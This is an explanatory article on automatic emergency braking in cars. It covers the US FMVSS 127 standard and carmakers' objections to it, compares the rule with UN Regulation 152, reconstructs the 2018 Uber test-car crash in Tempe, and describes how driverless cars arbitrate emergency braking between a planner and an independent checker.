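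Sensor range mattered most in early systems. A Canadian version of Volvo's 2008 announcement listed the range of the City Safety laser as 10 m, more than the 4 m in the American version. Even with 10 m, a car braking at 8 m/s² could stop from no more than about 45 km/h. Range does not explain BMW's limit of 60 km/h, because the BMW camera could detect vehicles 120 m away and stopping from 60 km/h takes only about 17 m. Tesla lists a range of up to 160 m for the current Model S, enough to stop from about 180 km/h in ideal conditions if the system recognised the obstacle at once.

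False radar echoes also cannot explain BMW's limit, because the system had no radar. Cost probably played a part. BMW presented the camera as a way to offer cruise control at a competitive price, and in the same year it sold the X5 with a system that could brake at much higher speeds.

Tests and regulations may also influence where carmakers set the limits. The European Union requires pedestrian braking at up to 60 km/h, according to newmobility.news, and Hyundai's limit of 65 km/h is only slightly higher. This is weak evidence, because regulators and Hyundai may both have chosen speeds at which the technology already worked well. Tests cannot explain why some carmakers offer braking at 200 km/h or more, far above the legal minimum, but they do give carmakers less reason to make it reliable at those speeds.

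## What do regulators require at higher speeds, and why do carmakers object?

From 2029, or 2031 if a proposed delay goes ahead, the United States will require new cars travelling at 80 km/h (50 mph) to stop before hitting a stationary vehicle, without any help from the driver. Carmakers object that a system can do this only by braking early, when the evidence of a coming collision is weaker and the driver could still steer around the obstacle.

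### What the American standard requires

In 2021 Congress ordered the government to set a minimum performance standard for AEB. NHTSA responded in May 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which covers cars, vans and pickups of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg).

The eCFR text requires emergency braking to operate between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph) for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph) for a pedestrian. The original proposal had no upper limits. NHTSA (2024) added them in the final rule.

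The requirement that AEB "operate" is weak near the top of this speed range. The standard defines AEB as a system that brakes to "avoid or mitigate" a collision, so a car travelling at 140 km/h that only slows down before hitting something may comply. Carmakers asked for a definition of "operate", but NHTSA (2024) replied that the definition of AEB was enough. Even so, some of the limits in the previous section would be too low for a new car, such as the Kia Soul's, whose system stops working at about 65 km/h.

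The track tests are much stricter because of the no-contact requirement, under which a car fails if it touches the target. The table shows the speeds at which NHTSA can test a car.

| Vehicle ahead | Driver does not brake | Driver brakes after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Braking from the same speed as the test car | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

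A driver who brakes does so about one second after the warning. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 m in that second and needs another 48 m to stop at 8 m/s². The warning must therefore come at least 76 m from a stationary vehicle, or 2.7 seconds before the car would hit it, unless the car starts braking before the driver does.

The tests with a braking vehicle ahead can be just as hard. At 80 km/h, NHTSA can set the gap between the two cars to as little as 12 m, about half a second of travel, and have the lead car brake at up to 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²). If the test car can brake at 8 m/s², the longest it can wait is:

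delay = √(2D(a₂ − a₁)/(a₁a₂))

D is the gap, and a₁ and a₂ are the decelerations of the lead car and the test car. The result is 1.4 seconds from the moment the lead car starts to brake. If the test car's brakes take half a second to reach full force, the system has only about 1.1 seconds to detect the change in speed and decide whether to brake.

The pedestrian tests use adult and child mannequins, in daylight and in the dark. In the dark tests, the light on the track is no more than 0.2 lux, roughly that of a full moon. NHTSA runs these tests with the car's low beams and again with its high beams. According to NHTSA, 77% of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

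Tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight. A car could therefore pass all of them and still fail to prevent a crash like the two fatal Ford crashes described earlier, which happened at night and at a higher speed than any in the tests.

The standard also bans a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off, except in police vehicles. Carmakers may let the system turn off in certain modes, such as when the car is towing a trailer. The ban prevents annoyed drivers from turning off the protection, but it also means they have to put up with any false braking.

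### The two false-activation tests

FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those road crews use to cover trenches. The plate is 2.4 m by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick. In the other, the car drives through a gap between two parked cars. In both, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration to what the driver's own braking would produce.

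The plate is a sensible choice because a conventional radar cannot detect that it is flat, even from 31 m away. A car at 80 km/h would have to start braking at that distance for a real obstacle. The gap between parked cars tests whether the system can distinguish objects near the car's path from objects in it.

The limit allows false warnings, as well as gentle false braking that lasts any length of time. A car that braked at just under 0.25 g for three seconds would lose about 26 km/h and still pass. A car that braked as hard as in the typical Tesla complaint, about 3.4 m/s², would fail, but only if it did so during the test.

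NHTSA calls the two tests only a baseline. They cannot cover every situation that might cause a system to make an error, and the agency expects carmakers to design for the others. Neither test includes a bridge, an overhead sign, a bend or a hill.

A few track runs also cannot measure how rare false braking is. In the earlier base-rate example, a system that mistook one harmless object in 10,000 for an obstacle would brake falsely seven or eight times a year for an average driver. If the steel plate were no harder to classify than the other objects, that system would pass a run over it 99.99% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in 10,000, NHTSA would need about 30,000 runs with no false braking.

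As alternatives to the track tests, the agency considered requiring carmakers to document how they guard against false braking, or requiring cars to store data about each activation. It adopted neither. Stored data would have been more useful than the tests for estimating how often cars brake falsely in traffic.

The crash-avoidance tests also have almost no clutter. The track is dry and nearly level, the car drives straight, and there are no structures overhead. Apart from the test equipment, nothing stands within 7.4 m of the car's path. A carmaker could therefore make these tests easier to pass by lowering the braking threshold, and only the tests with the plate and the parked cars would show whether the car then brakes unnecessarily.

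### Would cars have to brake too early?

Carmakers mainly object that a system that passes the test will sometimes brake when the driver is about to change lanes. As calculated earlier, a car has to start braking about 1.4 seconds before impact to stop from 80 km/h, but the driver can still steer clear until about 0.8 seconds before impact.

Carmakers also argue that braking earlier means acting on weaker evidence. If the system waited until the last point at which the driver could steer around the obstacle, the car would be 17 m away instead of 31 m. The radar echo would then be about eleven times as strong, and a radar that takes 25 measurements a second would have taken 16 more.

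The argument about evidence is stronger than the one about steering, because the test leaves designers some freedom to protect a driver who is steering. After the warning, the test driver releases the accelerator and keeps the car straight. A system could therefore hold off braking when the driver turns the wheel, signals or keeps accelerating, and still pass. It would wrongly interrupt only drivers who were about to swerve but had not yet shown it, who are a small part of all the drivers who could still swerve.

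According to NHTSA, the carmakers asked in their petitions for the rule to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs only half a metre to stop from 10 km/h, so a car travelling at 80 km/h could start braking only about 0.02 seconds later. For the system to wait until the last point at which the driver could steer around the obstacle, the rule would have to allow the car to hit it at 54 km/h, which the carmakers did not request.

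Allowing light contact would help more at low speed. From 16 km/h, the same half metre gives the car about a tenth of a second more before it must brake. Allowing contact would also keep a carmaker from failing a test because its car stopped a few centimetres too late.

### Can cars pass the tests?

NHTSA bases its case on track results. In its earlier research, three of eleven cars from model years 2019 and 2020 avoided a stationary car at speeds up to 72 km/h. It later tested six cars from model year 2023, and one of them avoided contact at least once in every vehicle test.

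The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group that represents carmakers, considers this too little evidence. It points out that the successful 2023 car still hit the target in some runs of the hardest test. It also argues that the 2023 results are of little use in judging the new standard, because carmakers designed those cars to meet only the 2016 pledge.

NHTSA draws the opposite conclusion, that if one car can nearly meet the standard without its maker having tried to, others should be able to meet it with five years' notice. That car also cost less than the average new car, so the agency does not expect the equipment to be expensive. It estimates that most cars need only new software and that 5% need a radar as a second sensor. American law lets the agency set standards that force carmakers to develop better technology, so it does not have to show that any existing car meets every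 requirement.

The success of one car out of six shows that the braking is physically possible, but not that a carmaker can achieve it reliably in every car it builds. The Alliance cites NHTSA research on three cars at 16 to 40 km/h, in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car that could only just stop in time from 80 km/h would hit the target at about 26 km/h if it braked 0.15 seconds late. To be sure of passing, a carmaker would have to make the car brake even earlier. NHTSA replies that every safety standard requires some margin for variation between cars, and that the Alliance gave no reason to think AEB was different.

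The carmakers also wanted the chance to repeat a failed run, for instance by passing five out of seven. They noted that the American standard for ordinary brakes allows several attempts. The effect depends on how reliable a car is:

| Share of runs in which the car avoids the target | Chance of passing all seven | Chance of passing at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 85% |
| 95% | 70% | 99.6% |
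| 99% | 93% | almost 100% |

NHTSA rejected the request for a rule that would require a car to avoid the target in five out of seven runs. If the runs are independent, that rule would be fair to a car that avoids 95% of collisions, but it would usually also pass a car that hits the target one time in five. A rule that allowed one failure in a longer series would separate the two cars better.

Newer cars perform better. NHTSA cites IIHS tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share that avoided it in every run rose from 10% in model year 2023 to 56% in model year 2024. Part of this steep rise may come from differences in which models IIHS tested, but carmakers were also responding to the harder test that IIHS introduced in 2024.

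A car needs 31% more distance to stop from 80 km/h than from 70 km/h. In AAA's tests, most of the newer cars stopped in time from 72 km/h, but none did from 89 km/h. The standard's limit of 80 km/h lies about halfway between those speeds.

Carmakers do not need to fit stronger brakes. NHTSA showed this with results from ordinary brake tests, in which most vehicles did much better than the law requires. The Alliance objected that a human driver presses the pedal in those tests, while AEB also has to recognise the danger. That is true, but it supports NHTSA's narrower point about the brakes, since it means the difficulty is in applying them soon enough.

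### Would false braking increase?

NHTSA argues that a well-designed system can avoid the collisions in the tests without braking falsely. Better sensors and software could make this possible. The standard itself would do little to stop carmakers from lowering the threshold for braking just to pass a test, but they are unlikely to do so because false braking brings complaints, bad publicity and sometimes a federal investigation.

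The track results show that one 2023 car could brake early enough, but they cannot settle the question because they do not show how often that car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of false-braking rates per million kilometres between the cars that do best in the tests and similar cars that do worse. If the best performers braked falsely no more often than the others, the carmakers' objection would be much weaker.

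The Cadillac study cannot fill this gap because its cars seldom braked hard at high speed, which cars will have to do to meet FMVSS 127.

NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at a cost of $354 million. It values the benefits at about $7.6 billion at a 3% discount rate, so even a tenth of them would be worth about twice the cost. False braking would have to cause a great many injuries to outweigh those benefits. It could do more damage indirectly, if drivers came to distrust the system and buyers demanded ways around the ban on off switches.

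The evidence so far favors NHTSA's view that cars can be made to stop in time, but the carmakers are right that nobody has shown how this will affect false braking.

### Rules elsewhere

The European Union and Japan, among others, apply UN Regulation No. 152, which is much more lenient than FMVSS 127 at high speed. The table compares the two, using the original 2020 version of the UN regulation as it applies to passenger cars.

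| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation No. 152 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| AEB must work for vehicles ahead | 10–145 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| AEB must work for pedestrians | 10–73 km/h | 20–60 km/h |
| Car must avoid a stationary vehicle by itself | up to 80 km/h | up to 40 km/h |
| Contact allowed at higher test speeds | none | up to 35 km/h, from 60 km/h |
| One failed run | counts as a failure | tester may repeat the run |
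| False braking | two track tests | carmaker must demonstrate its safeguards |
| Off switch | banned, with exceptions | allowed |

The UN regulation in effect accommodates the carmakers' argument about steering, since it allows a system to wait to brake until about the last point at which the driver could steer clear. But it requires nothing above 60 km/h, where most deaths in rear-end crashes occur.

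It also treats false braking differently, by requiring carmakers to show an independent assessor how they designed the system to avoid braking when the driver would see no danger. This assessment can cover bends, bridges and other situations that would be hard to stage on a track, but it depends more on what the carmaker discloses. Regulators could use both methods, with track tests to check a few cases directly and an assessment to cover many more on paper.

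China had a voluntary standard until GB 39901-2025 replaced it with a mandatory one for light vehicles.

Euro NCAP is a ratings programme, not a regulator, so it cannot keep a car off the market. It awards points for performance, so a car can collide with the target in some tests and still earn a good rating. A ratings programme can therefore set tests that many cars fail, and reward cars that slow down a lot but do not stop in time. The rapid improvement in the IIHS test suggests that ratings can work quickly. However, they have less effect on carmakers whose customers do not look at them, and NHTSA argues that only regulation can ensure that every new car reaches a minimum level.

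### The court challenge and the proposed delay

NHTSA rejected most of the carmakers' requests in November 2024, but it corrected one pedestrian test that was harder than it intended for very narrow vehicles. John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, called the decision "disastrous" and said the rule would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety.

On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard (*Petition for Review*, 2025). Three days later the new Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. NHTSA (2025) then moved the effective date of its November amendments to 20 March 2025 but kept the 2029 deadline for carmakers.

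The court has not ruled on the standard. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the government asked the court in February 2025 to put the case on hold during a review, and that the Alliance did not oppose this. The case was still on hold in April 2026. By then the government had told the court that it was preparing to give carmakers two more years to meet the "challenging aspects of the standard".

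NHTSA published that proposal on 24 November 2026. Large carmakers would have until 1 September 2031 to comply, and small ones until 1 September 2032. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the main reason for the extension is that model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency also proposes to clarify how far the speed in a test may differ from the target, and to add a procedure to check that a car detects faults in its own system.

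These results are weaker evidence for a delay than they seem. Carmakers had largely designed their 2025 models before NHTSA adopted the standard in May 2024, so the tests don't show what carmakers can achieve by 2029 when they design to meet it. The agency also said in 2024 that it expected the technology to need more time, so it extended the deadline from the three or four years it first proposed to five. Still, if few cars can yet stop consistently from 80 km/h, three years is a short time for carmakers that redesign a model only about every five years.

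NHTSA is also asking the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which suggests that it no longer considers the question settled. Comments are due within 60 days of the proposal's official publication. Carmakers are best placed to answer because they can collect records from their own cars. They also have an interest in the outcome, so their figures would be more convincing if they released them for all their models, along with the distance driven and the method for deciding which activations were false.

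NHTSA (2025) also postponed a tougher emergency braking test and a new pedestrian test in its ratings programme from model year 2026 to 2027, so buyers will wait longer for official ratings that show which cars perform best.

Safety groups oppose the delay. In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls it unnecessary and points out that about 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. That figure is less relevant than it sounds, because it includes systems that meet only the low standard of the 2016 pledge. The group's stronger point is that the delay would lead to more deaths. If each year's new cars would save 362 lives under the standard, a two-year delay would mean about 720 more deaths. The true number is probably lower, since NHTSA expects many models to comply before the deadline as carmakers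 redesign them.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking too.

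## Why did Uber's self-driving test car have its emergency braking switched off?

Uber switched off the factory emergency braking on its self-driving Volvo test cars because Uber's radars could interfere with Volvo's and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. Uber's own software could brake, but in an emergency it first waited a second in case the alarm was false. On 18 March 2018, neither system braked hard for Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died after being hit by a self-driving car.

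The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An Uber employee, the "operator", sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the computer made a mistake. The crash happened at night, but the road was dry and had street lights. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account of it.

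### The last six seconds

The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). Uber limited its software to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could stop the car from that speed in about 28 m. The sensors therefore detected her early enough for the car to stop, but the software did not work out where she was going.

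The software predicted an object's path from the object's classification and previous positions. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane, and treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions and started the prediction again.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
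|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
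| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. The software could have detected this from her successive positions, even without identifying her, but it kept discarding them.

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it could have predicted her path only by tracking her consistently. Uber knew that people crossed there and at other places without a crosswalk. It trained its operators to watch for these pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

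At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object to the right, the direction Herzberg was walking. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible. The software detected an emergency and began its one-second delay. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The car had slowed by about 5 mph since detecting her, almost entirely because it was approaching a planned right turn.

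### Why Uber disabled Volvo's system

The XC90 came with a version of City Safety that could warn the driver and brake for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically when Uber's computer took over. Volvo gave Uber the access it needed to set this up.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records two reasons that the two companies gave investigators. One was that both sets of radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Interference from passing cars is usually brief, but these radars were on the same car and would have been close together on every trip.

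The other reason was that Volvo had not designed the brake module to receive commands from two systems. If City Safety had commanded full braking while Uber's computer was trying to steer around an obstacle, the module would have had no rule for which command to follow. According to Streetsblog, Uber officials also pointed out that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver.

These were real problems, but Uber and Volvo solved both within nine months of the crash. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, and the companies agreed when each system would have priority. The NTSB criticised Uber for disabling Volvo's warning and braking systems without fully replacing their functions. Disabling them broke no federal safety standard, because none required emergency braking at the time.

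### Why Uber's software waited

Uber's software classified a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of more than 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression", while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not alert them that the delay had begun.

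Uber told investigators that it was concerned that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, gives the company's reason as reducing "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report shows that the software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but only under certain conditions, whereas the preliminary report had implied that emergency braking was off while the computer was driving.

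Uber's concern was plausible, since a car passes far more harmless objects than real hazards. Its test cars had also been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. But the NTSB does not say whether any of the test cars had braked unexpectedly, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the software.

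Passenger comfort may also have been a reason. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, in which two anonymous Uber sources said the company had made its braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. Uber was trying to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of that year, and passengers dislike sudden braking.

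The delay mattered because, at 43 mph, the car travelled about 19 m in one second, most of the distance it needed to stop.

After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. Early AEB systems did almost the opposite, braking fully only once a collision was unavoidable.

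These rules made hard braking unlikely in any real emergency. By definition, an emergency already required more braking than the software allowed. A second later the car would be closer and need to brake even harder, unless the other road user had moved out of the way or the operator had stepped in.

Removing the delay might still not have saved Herzberg. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the impact point. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed more than a second to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and the car would still have hit her at about 50 km/h if she had stayed in its path. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h. The slower approach would also have given her about 0.3 seconds more to get clear.

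### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. In the simulations, the system detected her as a threat from 50 m away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. With no action by the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

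In the 17 successful cases, braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk out of its path. Volvo assumed that she kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed, but video shows her looking towards the car about a second before impact. If she had stopped in surprise, the car might have hit her even with the braking.

Volvo also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which makes the result a best case. City Safety was specified to respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was slightly above that limit 1.4 seconds before impact. The system could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would have left it travelling at about 15 mph, yet the simulated impacts were all below 10 mph. The NTSB does not explain this difference.

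Physical tests give some support to Volvo's conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course using a standard 2017 XC90 and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Euro NCAP had found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid an adult crossing the road at car speeds up to 60 km/h, but the Uber car was travelling 10 km/h faster than that.

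David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, told Claims Journal (2018) that Herzberg might not have died if Volvo's system had been able to intervene.

The warning alone might have helped. Given 2.5 seconds before impact, it would have left the operator about 1.4 seconds to look up and brake as hard as the car could. A distracted person might not have managed that, but in the actual crash the first alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

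### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch either the road or the automated system as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled Uber's system, but its records showed no activity at the time.

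An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. This seems about one second too low, because the investigators allowed the full 2.1 seconds that the car takes to stop, when she could have started braking half that long before the car would have hit Herzberg.

The operator's inattention was also predictable. People watch a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, which psychologists call automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times with the computer driving. On the first lap that night, she looked down for 26.5 consecutive seconds on the road where the crash later happened.

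Uber had made such lapses more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, so nobody else was there to notice the hazard or the phone. It had a camera facing the operator but rarely checked the recordings. From those it did check, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

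The unit running the tests also lacked a formal safety plan. It had a team working on the system's technical safety but no separate division or manager for operational safety, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

The NTSB concluded that poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of protection against complacency contributed to the crash, and that all three resulted from Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine. The NTSB found separately that disabling Volvo's system and not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had both increased the risk, although its statement of probable cause does not name the braking design.

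These decisions were more dangerous together, because restricting automatic braking made the operator the main protection in an emergency, and Uber did little to make sure she was watching.

Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). It put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also created an independent safety department and began work on a formal safety management system. In April 2024, after another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving unit, the NTSB closed its recommendation to complete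 that work, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

Volvo's warning and emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's computer drove. Uber also removed the one-second delay and let its software brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. The company reported no increase in false alarms. That report is limited evidence about faster roads, because a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 9 m to stop from 25 mph and 29 m from 45 mph.

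The most important changes were to earlier steps in the software. It now kept an object's previous positions when the classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When Uber ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 m, predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers knew well, so it does not show how the software would have handled an unfamiliar one. But with four seconds left, a deceleration of less than 3 m/s² would have stopped the car in time, without emergency braking.

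## How does a driverless car brake in an emergency?

In a driverless car, the software that steers and sets the speed also brakes in an emergency. Many developers add a second system that can brake if the first makes a mistake. Neither can rely on a human to watch the road, so the car has to respond to a stopped vehicle at every speed it travels. A carmaker can let driver assistance ignore a doubtful object because the driver is responsible for watching the road. Ford, for example, made its cruise control disregard stationary vehicles at motorway speeds.

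It also has nobody to correct false braking, because a passenger in a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, cannot press the accelerator to override it.

### Slowing down before there is an emergency

AEB mostly does nothing until it brakes hard, because gentle early braking would annoy drivers who had already seen the hazard. A driverless car always controls its own speed, so it can slow down a little whenever the evidence is unclear.

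Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) detects something 100 m ahead that could be a stopped car or a steel plate. If it continues at the same speed, it has 3.75 seconds before it must brake at 8 m/s² to stop in time. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for the first two seconds, it slows to 16 m/s and needs only 16 m to stop instead of 25 m. It then has five seconds in total to identify the object, and it can get closer before deciding.

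If the object turns out to be a steel plate, the car has slowed by 14 km/h unnecessarily. A driver following one second (20 m) behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, gets about 6 m closer.

The distance at which a car can recognise obstacles also limits how fast it should drive. If it reliably recognises a stationary object only within a distance R, the highest speed from which it can stop is:

speed = √(2aR)

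Here a is the deceleration. When R is 60 m, the result is 112 km/h for hard braking at 8 m/s² and 68 km/h for gentle braking at 3 m/s². Both figures ignore processing time and the time the brakes take to build up force.

Developers want sensors that recognise obstacles from far away and in varied conditions, which is one reason to combine several kinds. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar can help show that a metal plate is flat, and cameras can read signs and recognise brake lights.

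Slowing down also protects people no sensor can detect yet. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked before it hit her.

Waymo argued that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would have allowed for the danger before the child appeared. He points out that it was drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. He acknowledges that outsiders do not know whether the car had already slowed down in response.

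Even at low speeds, a difference of 5 mph can determine whether a car hits someone. If a child steps out 3 m ahead, a car doing 17 mph hits the child at about 7 mph, even if it immediately brakes at 8 m/s². With the same braking, a car doing 12 mph (19 km/h) stops in less than 2 m.

### One planner for all driving

The simplest design uses a single planner. Perception software uses sensor measurements to locate and identify objects, and prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. The planner compares possible paths and speeds and chooses one that is safe, legal and reasonably comfortable. It brakes hard when every gentler option would lead to a collision, so emergency braking needs no separate trigger.

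A single planner can compare braking with steering and account for the traffic behind. But an early mistake can affect every later step. In the Tempe crash, the software that kept losing track of the pedestrian's path also decided when to brake.

*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's main driving model, which has two parts that work at different speeds. One combines camera, lidar and radar data over time so that the car can react quickly. The other interprets complicated scenes using a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text. A third part uses both results to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's own driving.

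Some developers train one neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking commands, an approach called end-to-end driving. Waymo (2026) rejects a purely end-to-end design because it is hard to understand how such a network reaches a decision, and adds an independent system that monitors every path the main model proposes.

### A planner with an independent checker

An independent checker can prevent a collision that a driverless car's main planning system has failed to foresee. In robotaxis made by Zoox, the main system plans a path, and a separate collision checker examines the same surroundings with its own perception software. If the checker finds the path unsafe, it can intervene, according to Zoox (2026).

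The checker has a narrower task than the planner. Zoox's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026) describes a system that uses geometric algorithms and neural networks to look for imminent collisions along the car's intended path. A geometric algorithm can detect a solid object in the way without identifying it.

The software that the chipmaker NVIDIA supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA also combines an end-to-end neural network, which does most of the driving, with a conventional safety system that runs alongside it and limits what it can do. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components of NVIDIA's full system. The CLA still has a human driver, so it does not test how well the design works without one.

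Waymo's checker also uses AI. If developers train a planner and its checker on similar data, both may fail in the same unusual situation. A checker that uses a different method is more likely to catch the planner's errors, but also more likely to flag correct decisions as errors.

*SafetyNet* (2021) measured the effect of such a safety layer in simulation. A neural network planned the car's path, and the safety layer replaced that path if it would, for example, take the car off the road or into another vehicle's predicted position. Adding the layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%.

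However, the safety layer also made the car drive more conservatively, so it was passive 29.5% more often. The safety layer helps less when the planner is better, because there are fewer collisions left to prevent. These results come from simulated traffic, which may have been easier for the safety layer to handle than real roads.

### Which command should the brakes follow?

When the planner and the checker issue conflicting commands, the car needs a rule for choosing between them. Engineers call this choice arbitration. Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking partly because the brakes in its test cars had no such rule.

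The patent *Brake arbitration* describes a simple rule in which the car follows whichever braking command has the highest deceleration. The emergency braking system has its own sensors and software, isolated from those that drive the car. If the driving system's planner commands 2 m/s² and the emergency system commands 8 m/s², the car brakes at 8 m/s². The planner cannot prevent the emergency system from braking, even when the planner has better evidence that the road is clear.

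Always choosing the hardest braking can also be dangerous if the planner is steering around the obstacle, because tyres share their grip between turning and braking. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, a swerve at 7 m/s² leaves √(8² − 7²), or about 3.9 m/s², for braking. Full braking during the swerve could make the car slide into the obstacle.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives the car under certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it normally plans its path from the combined data of all its sensors. It also checks safety limits separately for each type of sensor, and switches to a fallback path if the car violates two or more. A false object from one sensor therefore doesn't trigger the fallback. The risk is that a real obstacle detected by only one sensor doesn't trigger it either, so the main system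 has to respond to it.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes two levels of arbitration. At the first level, several neural networks interpret the surroundings, and a voting mechanism resolves their differences. At the second, the car can switch to an independent perception system that does not use AI if the neural networks become unreliable.

Designs like these can stop a car unnecessarily. *The Safety Shell* (2023) finds that different perception systems often disagree in ways that do not matter for safety, for example about an object's exact position. If each disagreement activates the fallback, the car may keep stopping in traffic. A designer can prevent this by making the system ignore small differences, but it will then miss some real errors.

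### Two channels of perception

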